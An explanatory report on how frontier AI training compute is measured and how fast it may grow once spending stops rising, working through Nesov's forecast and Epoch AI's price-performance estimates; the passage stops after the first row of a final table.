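# Frontier AI training compute growth after spending stops rising

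## What frontier training compute is and how its growth is counted

Frontier training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train the largest AI models of a given time. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organization Epoch AI, puts its growth for language models at about fivefold a year since 2020. Part of that growth comes from better chips, but more of it comes from developers spending more on training.

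Developers cannot raise budgets at this pace indefinitely. When budgets stop rising, training compute will probably keep growing, because a fixed sum buys more computing power each year as hardware improves, but its growth will fall well below five times a year. Analysts disagree about how far growth will fall and when, partly because people use the word "compute" for several quantities that grow at different rates.

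### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, the developer feeds the model text as tokens (words or parts of words), measures how badly it predicts the next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplications and additions, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run, unlike chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second.

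Developers train on specialized chips, many thousands at a time. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the standard way to estimate the total from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × running time in seconds

Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. Real runs fall well short of it because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. According to Erben and colleagues, most state-of-the-art runs last two to four months.

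Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second each, which is close to the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. The run achieves 40% utilization and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is:

10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the main training phase of its largest model. The team used up to 16,384 H100s, and at that number each chip delivered about 400 trillion FLOP per second, or 41% of peak. At that speed, the full set would need about 67 days of uninterrupted work. The total can also be checked without hardware data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Meta's model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on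 15.6 trillion tokens, and multiplying those two numbers by six again gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

Leading developers now publish few of these details, so outsiders have to estimate. When Epoch AI has to guess both the hardware and the running time, it labels the result "speculative", meaning the true figure could plausibly be about 31 times higher or lower. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 has this label. Because a growth rate compares models with one another, only errors that vary from model to model distort it, and they matter most over short periods.

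Two counting conventions also affect the growth rate. Epoch AI dates a model by its public release, since outsiders often do not know when training began. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Epoch AI's director said that the models companies were testing internally could be two or even four times larger than those already public. Epoch AI also counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although a chip can typically perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second. A developer who switches to 8-bit numbers can therefore record more compute on the same chips in the same time.

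Training compute matters because a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls in a regular way as compute rises. Researchers call the fitted curves scaling laws, and developers use them for planning. Meta's team first trained small models on budgets of up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, then used the results to choose the size of its largest model and to forecast that model's score on a reasoning test. The forecast extrapolated across almost four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and was only slightly too low. However, each further improvement of a given size requires multiplying compute again, so adding the same number of FLOP achieves less each time. Lower loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute helps to predict average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any single task, and that modest extra training after the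 main phase can greatly improve a particular skill, such as step-by-step reasoning.

### Four quantities that share one name

Discussions of AI compute may refer to any of the following:

- the compute of one training run, which is the number of FLOP that went into a single model
- a developer's R&D compute, which covers its training runs together with experiments, the generation of artificial training data and models it never releases, but excludes the compute that serves users
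- installed compute, which is all the AI chips in operation in the world, weighted by speed
- new capacity, which is the computing power of the chips that manufacturers sell, or data centers add, in a given quarter or year.

Analysts usually state installed compute and new capacity in H100-equivalents. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases the comparison on peak speed in 8-bit operations, so the unit measures the most that chips could do, regardless of utilization.

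A single training run takes up a small part of a developer's R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that all final runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers, over slightly later periods. The shares of FLOP may be higher, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

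A developer can therefore enlarge its biggest run for some time by moving chips away from experiments, even if its total compute stays flat. It can also shrink its biggest run while its total grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although Epoch projected that the company's R&D compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A count of final runs alone would have shown a decline in that period.

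One developer's compute can also grow at a different rate from the world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used around 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving users combined. Developers with a small share can grow faster than the world total for a while by taking capacity that would otherwise go to others. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with 20% of world compute between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five, after which their compute can grow little faster than the world total.

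Installed compute is the total computing power in place, while new capacity is the amount added each year. Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and adds another 10 million every year, with no retirements. New capacity stays flat, but installed compute grows by 100% in the first year, 50% in the second and about 33% in the third. So when chip sales level off, the world's computing power continues to rise for years, at a falling rate. The two also grow at different rates during a boom. Epoch AI estimates that installed compute tripled in 2025, while new capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024.

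### Who pays, and in which dollars

Among frontier developers, Google and Meta mostly own their chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from hyperscalers (the largest cloud and data-center companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google). Hyperscalers pay for buildings and chips in advance, as capital expenditure (capex), and recover the money from customers or from their own products. Epoch AI expects AI capex across the industry to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

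Anthropic, which rents computing power, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its October 2026 prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* notes that Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. When Amazon buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, their cost appears first in Amazon's capex and later in Anthropic's compute bill, so adding the two would count it twice.

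Compute growth also depends on which kind of spending stops rising. A developer with a flat rental bill can add compute only as fast as the price of an hour of computing falls. A company that owns its chips and spends the same sum on new ones every year keeps adding to its stock until the chips it retires cancel out the chips it buys. In this report, a spending plateau is the point after which inflation-adjusted spending on frontier training no longer rises. Capex at the hyperscalers may flatten before or after that point.

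Adjusting spending for inflation avoids counting general price increases as growth. If prices rise by 3% a year, a budget that goes from $10 billion to $11.6 billion over five years has not grown in real terms. The adjustment should use general inflation, not chip prices, so that cheaper computing is counted only once, as better price-performance (the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys), and not again as higher spending. Epoch AI's dashboard follows this practice and measures price-performance in constant 2025 dollars.

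### How growth factors combine

A growth factor is the multiple by which a quantity grows in a year, so growth of 49% is a factor of 1.49 and growth of 300% is a factor of 4. When one quantity is the product of others, its growth factor is the product of theirs. On the dashboard, training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Their product is about 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute, although the figures cover different periods and the match is partly luck. If spending stops rising, its factor is 1, and the residual growth rate of training compute is the growth rate of chip performance per dollar, provided that nothing else changes.

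Each cause's share of compute growth can be measured with logarithms, because the growth factors multiply and their logarithms add. In a separate analysis of the largest models, Epoch AI found that chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips per run by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. The base-ten logarithms of these factors are 0.15, 0.23 and 0.18, which sum to 0.56, so the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the combined growth. These logarithms are also the growth rates in orders of magnitude per year, a unit used throughout the literature.

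Growth that is "three times slower" or "four times slower" also refers to a ratio of logarithms. In the interview with Sevilla, Filan asked whether compute, growing fourfold a year, was growing 12 times as much as hardware efficiency, growing 35% a year. Sevilla advised him to compare orders of magnitude, about 0.6 a year against 0.12, which gives a ratio of roughly five. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, likewise describes a fall from 3.55 times a year to 1.4 times a year as "3.7x slower". Dividing 3.55 by 1.4 gives only about 2.5, but the ratio of their logarithms is a little under 3.8.

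The ratio of logarithms is how many times longer the same increase takes. In the table, both series start at 1 and compound.

| Years elapsed | Compute at 4x a year | Compute at 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 256 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.4 |

From the same starting point, compute growing 4-fold a year would after one year be almost three times as large as compute growing 1.4-fold a year, and after five years about 190 times as large. Growth of 4-fold a year produces a 1,024-fold increase in five years. At 1.4-fold a year, the same increase would take between 20 and 21 years, about four times as long. A residual rate of 1.5-fold a year would shorten that to about 17 years and raise the five-year increase from about 5.4-fold to about 7.6-fold.

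## The arithmetic argument for a slowdown

The argument for a slowdown starts from the way growth factors multiply. For the largest training runs:

growth of training compute = growth of spending × growth of price-performance × growth of any other factor

The other factors include utilization, running time and the number format the chips use. The equation holds by definition, so analysts disagree only about how each factor will behave once developers stop raising their budgets. If spending is flat and the other factors don't change, training compute grows only as fast as price-performance.

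The other factors can keep raising compute only for a while. A run that achieves 40% of peak speed can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from better utilization. A longer run performs more operations, but it ties up the chips and delays the finished model.

### Nesov's calculation

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, worked through the argument in May 2025 in *Slowdown After 2028*. He estimated the speed and cost of the largest training systems (all the chips that work together on one training run) at two-year intervals and extended the trend until the cost became implausible.

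| Year | Chips | Speed per chip (FLOP per second) | Speed of system (FLOP per second) | Cost of system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100s | 0.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 7.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | no estimate |
| 2024 | about 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | $22–28 billion |
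| 2028 (projected) | no estimate | no estimate | 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | $140 billion |
| 2030 (projected) | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | $770 billion |

The A100, H100 and Blackwell are successive generations of Nvidia chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the 2022 system, whose size Nesov took from rumors and outside estimates. The 2024 row represents the systems used to train GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. The 2026 row describes a data center in Abilene, Texas, planned for OpenAI.

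On these figures, the speed of the largest system rises by a factor of about 153 between 2022 and 2026. Nesov rounds this to 160, which is 3.55x a year over four years. Uncertainty about the number of chips at the Abilene site has little effect on this rate, since 400,000 chips would give 3.4x a year and 500,000 would give 3.6x.

Nesov compares costs only for 2024 and 2026, and the midpoint of his range rises from $4.5 billion to $25 billion, or about 2.35x a year. The H100 system cost roughly $45,000 for each 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. A Blackwell chip costs about $55,000 installed but is 2.5 times as fast, so the same speed costs about $22,000. Price-performance therefore doubles in two years, or 1.42x a year, close to the long-run rate of 1.39x that Nesov cites from Epoch AI.

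Multiplying 2.35 by 1.42 gives 3.3, which is lower than 3.55 because the cost figures cover only 2024 to 2026, when the speed of the largest system grows by 3.3x a year. The 3.55x figure also covers 2022 to 2024, when that speed grew by 3.7x a year.

The cost comparison may not count infrastructure consistently. Nesov's breakdown of the H100 system includes about $500 million for land, buildings, power and cooling. In a later reply he put this infrastructure at $60 billion for a system with $140 billion of computing hardware, a much larger share. If the Abilene estimate leaves out a similar share, price-performance improved by only about 1.2x a year between 2024 and 2026. The forecast does not depend on this comparison, since Nesov could take the residual rate from Epoch AI's longer series.

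If costs keep growing 2.35x per year, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered "borderline plausible". By 2030 it would cost $770 billion, which he thought probably could not happen unless AI had become far more capable by then. He therefore placed the spending plateau at about 2028 or 2029.

By his estimate, the 2028 system would be about 2,000 times as fast as the 2022 one, which matches six years of growth at 3.55x a year. His cost and price-performance figures, used on their own, give a slightly slower system, about 1,800 times as fast as the 2022 one.

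After the plateau, compute grows at 1.4x a year. The time it takes to grow by another factor of 2,000 is:

log(2,000) ÷ log(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years

Nesov rounds this to 22 years and concludes that AI developers would need until about 2050 to repeat the scaling of 2022 to 2028. Using the lower factor of 1,800 shortens the estimate by a few months.

### How the result depends on the inputs

The waiting time depends heavily on the residual growth rate, as the table shows for a 2,000x increase starting in 2028.

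| Residual growth factor | Basis | Years needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | a marked slowdown in hardware progress | 42 | 2070 |
| 1.3 | low end of the older estimates | 29 | 2057 |
| 1.4 | Nesov's assumption | 22.6 | 2051 |
| 1.49 | Epoch AI's dashboard | 19 | 2047 |
| 1.56 | a reader's reply to Nesov | 17 | 2045 |

Raising the rate from 1.3x to 1.56x brings the date forward by 12 years. Even at the highest rate in the table, growth is nearly three times slower than the 3.55x trend, measured by the ratio of logarithms.

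A higher estimate of current growth makes the slowdown steeper but does not change the growth rate after spending plateaus. At the fivefold annual growth on Epoch AI's dashboard, compute increases by a factor of about 15,600 in six years, rather than 2,000. Repeating that increase would take about 24 years at 1.49x a year, or 29 years at 1.4x.

The later spending plateaus, the more compute developers have when the slow period begins. Two extra years of growth at 3.55x per year multiply compute by 12.6, an increase that takes seven and a half years at 1.4x per year.

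Nesov was unsure about this date because he saw too little public discussion of 5-gigawatt data centers, the size his 2028 system would need, to be confident that developers would build them on time. He thought 2 gigawatts more likely for 2028, with 5-gigawatt sites following between 2029 and 2031. But he added that in 2023 there had been no clear sign of the 1-gigawatt sites of 2026 either.

### Budgets that keep growing slowly

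Completely flat spending is a limiting case. As the economy grows and more people use AI, developers can afford somewhat larger systems even without a breakthrough. Nesov accepted this in the discussion below his essay and used an earlier investment boom to estimate the effect.

Around 2000, the largest telecommunications projects of the dot-com bubble cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Nesov estimated that in 2025 a hyperscaler could afford about $80 billion a year in capex, three to four times as much. He assumed capex would grow by a similar factor by 2050, from $140 billion to $420 billion a year. Since Nvidia releases a major new generation of hardware about every two years, he assumed one training system could cost two years of capex, or $840 billion.

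With a budget six times as large, the second 2,000x increase in compute comes about five years sooner, in 2045. That sixfold increase in budget, spread over 22 years, is spending growth of nearly 1.1x a year.

The part of this adjustment that comes from companies getting richer, a factor of three, is secure. The remaining factor of two arises because Nesov compares two years of capex in 2050 with the price of a single project in 2028. Without that factor of two, spending grows by about 1.05x a year and the second 2,000x takes about 20 years.

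The $80 billion figure is also out of date, because AI capex has since risen sharply. Using a 2026 figure would give a faster long-run growth rate, but it would measure from the peak of one boom to what may be the peak of another.

One reader had reached a similar rate from the supply of chips instead of budgets. He expected chip production to grow by 1.3x a year and chip efficiency by 1.2x, which gives 1.56x. He then set the two estimates side by side:

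- 1.3x production × 1.2x efficiency ≈ 1.55x a year
- 1.1x investment × 1.4x price-performance ≈ 1.55x a year.

Nesov agreed that this was roughly plausible for 2028 to 2045, although he doubted that worldwide chip supply is a good guide to what a single company can spend. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because both were guessing about two decades ahead and the reader suggested that his own figure might be too high.

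Nesov also expected spending to grow unevenly rather than at a steady 1.1x. He expected a painful contraction in the early 2030s, in which many AI and cloud companies fail, followed by faster growth from a lower base. In that case 1.55x would be an average over the whole period, and compute would probably grow more slowly at the start.

### Whether price-performance would hold up

The calculation treats spending and price-performance as independent, which another reader questioned. Chip designers and manufacturers pay for research out of their sales, and each further gain in efficiency has tended to require more research than the last. If spending on chips stops growing, research budgets may stop growing too, and hardware progress could nearly stop. The price-performance factor would then fall towards 1 when the spending factor is set to 1.

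Nesov replied that the 1.4x rate was an anchor for discussion, not a confident prediction. He gave two reasons why it might survive:

- The trend in price-performance has continued even though, in his view, growth in the number of transistors per chip has mostly stopped. Gains now come from elsewhere, such as packaging that makes the rest of the data center cheaper.
- New chip technology takes many years to reach the market, so research funded by the boom of the 2020s could still lower costs in the 2030s.

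He accepted that the slowdown would be more severe than he had calculated if price-performance also stalled. The 1.2x row in the table roughly illustrates the effect. His second reason would also only delay the problem, because the benefit of past research eventually runs out.

Other readers pointed to Nvidia's high profit margins. If competition lowered them, developers could buy more computing power for the same money, but this one-time gain would not permanently raise the growth rate.

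### The condition of no commercial transformation

Nesov argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 if AI has not delivered "a transformative commercial success by then". His calculation assumes no such success, so it is not evidence that AI will fail to transform the economy this decade.

When a reader asked how much revenue would justify continued growth, Nesov gave two reference points. Today's technology giants earn on the order of $100 billion a year from products that are mildly useful to almost everyone, and the most successful AI companies might earn about the same if AI systems do not become much better. If AI systems become good enough to do a substantial part of the world's paid work, the market is worth tens of trillions of dollars a year.

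The first case fits a plateau. Nesov thought one company could sustain a $200 billion project every two years, including buildings and power, or $100 billion a year. A $770 billion system spread over two years would cost $385 billion a year, almost four times the revenue he had in mind. In the second case, the same system would cost only a few percent of the available market, so the limit he describes would not apply.

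The reader objected that estimates of a future market are too speculative to guide investment. Companies can see what their last round of spending earned before they commit to the next, so forecasters should predict revenue and check the predictions as results arrive. That would make the condition specific enough for outsiders to test before 2029.

Spending had not levelled off by 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025. The $50 billion is half of the $100 billion a year that Nesov considers sustainable, although it includes the cost of serving users. OpenAI also forecast internally that its data-center capacity would rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity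 would grow 2.5x a year, down from 3x a year between 2023 and 2025.

Nesov said that he did not particularly expect his scenario to happen but could not confidently rule it out. It also requires that no other transformative advance occur before 2045, and that reasoning training (in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers) fail to produce broad new abilities at larger scale.

### Nesov's revised figures in 2026

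*Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) gives a new series of estimates for the main training phase of the largest models, by model year. The growth factors in the last column follow from these estimates.

| Model year | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | – |
| 2024 | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 9.5x |
| 2025 | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.0x |
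| 2026 | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.2x |
| 2027 | 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 4.6x |
| 2028 | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 3.3x |
| 2029 | 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 4.0x |
| 2030 | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 1.3x |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 2.2x |

Compute grows by almost 4x a year from 2023 to 2029, slightly faster than in the 2025 essay, because Nesov now assumes that developers train in 8-bit numbers. This doubles the speed he assigns to H100s, but the A100s behind the 2023 figure did not support 8-bit training, so the change inflates the increase from 2023 to 2024. Without the doubling, compute rises by a factor of about 1,900 in six years, or 3.5x a year, almost the same as his earlier result.

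The timing has also barely changed. The 2029 model would train on about 5 gigawatts of chips available in late 2028, the same power as the 2028 system in the first calculation. The 2028 system now relies on Nvidia's Rubin chips, which favor 8-bit arithmetic more strongly than earlier generations did.

Nesov's reason for the slowdown has changed. He projects that compute will grow by about 1.7x a year from 2029 to 2031, but he now derives this from an industry forecast of how much data-center power will come online worldwide, part of which he assigns to a single developer, instead of from a limit on budgets. The two annual steps, 1.3x and 2.2x, differ mainly because he expects a different generation of chips to be free for training each year. They are too uneven, and the series ends too soon, to confirm or contradict a long-run rate of 1.4x.

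## Measurements of how fast compute per dollar improves

Nesov took his residual rate of about 1.4x a year from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers chips released up to 2023. Epoch AI has since estimated that the compute buyers got per dollar grew 1.49x a year between 2023 and 2025. The two figures are based on different chips, prices and kinds of arithmetic.

### Where the figure of 1.3x to 1.4x comes from

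Most older estimates concern graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use most for AI training. Researchers divide each GPU's peak speed by its price, then fit an exponential trend to the results by release date.

Epoch AI first measured how fast compute per dollar improves using 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It used each chip's speed on 32-bit numbers (FP32), the format for which it had the most data. Compute per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is growth of 1.33x a year. Previous estimates of the doubling time for GPUs had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, and some relied on very few chips.

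The sample included 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning. Their price-performance doubled every 2.07 years, but the 95% interval was wide, from 1.54 to 3.13 years, because there were so few of these chips. Epoch AI suspected that part of the faster growth came from researchers choosing better GPUs over time. It considered 2.5 years more reliable and thought a doubling time below two years was implausible.

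In the 2023 study behind Nesov's figure, which used 33 AI chips with known or estimated prices, FP32 performance per inflation-adjusted dollar doubled every 2.1 years, with a 90% range of 1.6 to 2.91 years. That range is equivalent to growth of 1.27x to 1.54x a year, so even this older estimate is compatible with 1.49x.

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the low end of the usual range. Epoch AI took the release price of a complete Nvidia server and divided it by eight, the number of GPUs inside, so the price per GPU includes a share of the server and the connections between its chips.

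| Estimate | Chips | Doubling time (years) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, 2006–2021, FP32 | 470 | 2.46 | 1.33 |
| Same study, 16-bit numbers (FP16) | 91 | 2.30 | 1.35 |
| Same study, GPUs used for machine learning | 26 | 2.07 | 1.40 |
| Same study, best price-performance in each month | 57 | 2.95 | 1.26 |
| 2023 study, AI chips, FP32 | 33 | 2.1 | 1.39 |
| Rahman, leading data-center GPUs | – | 2.6 | 1.30 |

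### What a dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

The studies above give every chip the same weight, whether its maker sold a thousand or a million. For its newest measurement, Epoch AI combined prices with estimated sales of 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter it calculated:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

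Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones gets the same score in both formats, so switching to shorter numbers does not count as progress. The switch does raise Epoch AI's training-compute estimates, so measured training compute could grow faster than this price-performance series for a time, even on a flat budget.

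The formula weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. If they spend $9 billion on a chip with a score of 1 and $1 billion on a chip with a score of 5, the weighted average is 1.4. An unweighted average would be 3.

On this measure, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> in the last quarter of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars (90% interval 36% to 66%), or a doubling every 1.7 years, which is faster than Epoch AI had once thought plausible. Without the inflation adjustment, the trend is 45% a year.

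Price-performance grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300. The averages and shares below come from the quarterly data.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q4 2023 | 0.89 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
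| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 47% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

The average can also change without any change in technology, because the mix of chips sold changes. In the first quarter of 2025, buyers spent about a tenth of their money on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed mainly for export under US restrictions. It delivered about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. Without it, that quarter's average would have been 1.75 instead of 1.60. H20 sales had disappeared from the series by the end of the year, which made the recorded rise during 2025 steeper.

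### Why the estimates differ

Measurements of compute per dollar depend heavily on the number format. An FP32 measure misses most of the benefit of tensor cores, which are parts of a chip that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, usually in shorter formats. According to Epoch AI's 2023 study, an H100 is about 15 times as fast in 16-bit tensor arithmetic as in ordinary FP32. AI developers can use that speed, so FP32 measures understate how much compute they get per dollar.

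Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, included tensor cores from the year they appeared. They studied 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs from 2007 to 2025 but could find prices for only about two thirds of them. Performance per dollar rose 41% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31% in 32-bit. They did not adjust prices for inflation. Doing so would raise both rates by a few percentage points and bring the 16-bit rate close to 45%.

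The 16-bit trend includes a large one-time gain. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. A tenfold gain spread over 18 years equals about 14% a year, so removing it would reduce growth in performance per dollar from 41% to about 24% a year. The 24% figure is probably too low, since some of the tenfold gain must have come from ordinary progress between generations.

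Measurements also disagree because they use different prices. Nvidia seldom publishes an official price for its best data-center chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Studies based on release prices may therefore use figures that few buyers paid. Epoch AI instead estimated purchase prices from reported transactions, order values and executives' statements. Its estimate for the H100 falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, but it uses a single price for every other chip and so misses their later discounts.

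Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, and the measurement uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, whose margins are usually lower than Nvidia's. Google's TPU v6e therefore scores 5.88 in late 2025, against 2.33 for Nvidia's GB300, but an outside customer would probably pay more for the same TPU. The effect on the average was still small at the end of 2025. The TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together accounted for about 5% of spending, and leaving them out lowers the average by 6%. Now that Google has begun selling TPUs to external customers, Epoch AI plans to adjust TPU costs in its chip sales data to reflect what those customers pay.

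The price of a chip also leaves out the rest of the data center. Suppose chips make up half the cost of a system and improve by 1.49x a year per dollar, while everything else improves by 1.2x. The whole system then improves by only 1.33x in the first year. Developers pay for the whole system, directly or through rent, so this slower rate is the one that would matter after spending plateaus. Rahman's 30% is based on server prices, which cover more of the system than chip prices do but still exclude buildings, power and cooling.

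All of these studies use peak speed, although chips often have to wait for data from memory, which has improved more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar (bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from memory) rose by only 7.8% a year, and memory capacity per dollar by 9%. For work that depends mainly on memory, performance per dollar therefore improved much more slowly than peak speed per dollar.

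Peak speed can understate progress as well. A November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. The 4.6x figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index measures total capacity for serving users, not training compute per dollar, but it suggests that the newest systems have eased some bottlenecks that peak speed does not reflect.

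### Whether twelve quarters can set a long-run rate

The 49% rate largely reflects the move from Nvidia's H100 to Blackwell. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year, while the trend fitted to all twelve quarters gives 49%. The fitted rate is higher because price-performance barely moved in the early quarters and rose steeply later. By the last quarter, most spending had already shifted to Blackwell, and average price-performance rose only 2.5%, or about 10% a year.

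The 90% interval does not remove this problem, because Epoch AI obtained it by repeatedly resampling the data and refitting the trend. Resampling shows roughly how uncertain the trend is within those three years, but not how good the next generation of chips will be.

Gains in performance per dollar vary widely between GPU generations. In early 2023, an H100 offered 27% more performance per dollar than an A100. In late 2024, a GB200 offered about 90% more than an H100. A three-year window that included only the first of these gains would have produced a much lower rate of improvement.

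A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast as Nvidia's P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much, after inflation, as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times better. Over nine years, that is an improvement of 1.49x a year, the same as the recent trend. But this compares only two chips, and the P100 came out a year before tensor cores, so the increase also includes that one-time gain.

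Compute per dollar for AI chips has therefore grown roughly 1.4x to 1.5x a year over the past decade, but that rate is less reliable as a forecast for the period after spending stops rising. Repeating it would require further gains as large as those from tensor cores, and the cost of the rest of the data center would have to fall nearly as fast as the cost of chips. The older range of 1.3x to 1.4x requires less progress, so it is the safer assumption for a calculation that spans decades.

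### What the hardware gains consist of

Compute per dollar can rise because engineers fit more transistors (the switches that carry out calculations) into the same area of silicon, because designers get more operations from each transistor, or because each unit of silicon area costs less.

Epoch AI's 2023 study gives a rough idea of the first two. FP32 speed per chip doubled every 2.3 years, or 1.35x a year, while transistors per chip doubled every 2.89 years, or 1.27x a year. The largest chips hardly grew in area, because manufacturing equipment cannot print a chip larger than 858 square millimeters. Most of the speed gain therefore came from density, and only about 1.06x a year came from designs that got more out of each transistor. The design share would be larger if the FP32 figures included tensor cores.

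In the discussion of Nesov's essay, one commenter gave a similar split: about 1.25x a year from density and 1.1x from Nvidia's designs. He then estimated each part up to 2045, on the assumption that nobody builds human-level AI before then:

- Density improves by 1.1x to 1.2x a year as current methods mature. Occasional larger advances bring the growth in operations per unit of area to about 1.25x.
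- Cost per unit of area falls by about 5% a year through better manufacturing. A one-time fourfold gain from lower Nvidia margins raises this part to about 1.1x a year.

The product is close to 1.4x a year, or about 1.3x without the gain from margins. Even this defence of the historical rate therefore depends partly on margins, where the gain can happen only once.

An older essay in the magazine Asterisk is more pessimistic about density. Moore's law originally concerned the number of transistors at the lowest price per transistor. Estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies suggest that this price stopped falling in 2011 and later rose. If so, denser chips have been faster, but their transistors have not been cheaper. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study, whose figures imply that a dollar bought about 1.3x as many transistors each year. The two sources use different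 samples and price measures, and the price of a finished GPU includes far more than the manufacture of its transistors, so neither source settles whether transistors kept getting cheaper.

The same essay predicted that conventional transistor shrinking would reach physical limits around 2030, because heat makes very small transistors switch at random and light cannot print ever finer patterns. Manufacturers could keep increasing density by stacking circuits in layers and joining several pieces of silicon in one package, which the essay estimated could raise density at least tenfold by 2030. Nvidia already joins two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell GPU. But every extra layer or piece of silicon costs money to make, so these methods may improve a chip's speed more than its price-performance.

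### Whether hardware progress depends on growing chip sales

One of Nesov's readers objected that a spending plateau would also hold back chip research. This objection is strongest for transistor density, because most of the additional money for density research will likely come from AI chips.

The split above gives a rough idea of the damage. Suppose design continues to add 1.1x a year and cheaper manufacturing 1.05x. Price-performance then grows as follows:

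| Growth in density | Growth in price-performance |
|---|---|
| 1.25x (past rate continues) | 1.44x |
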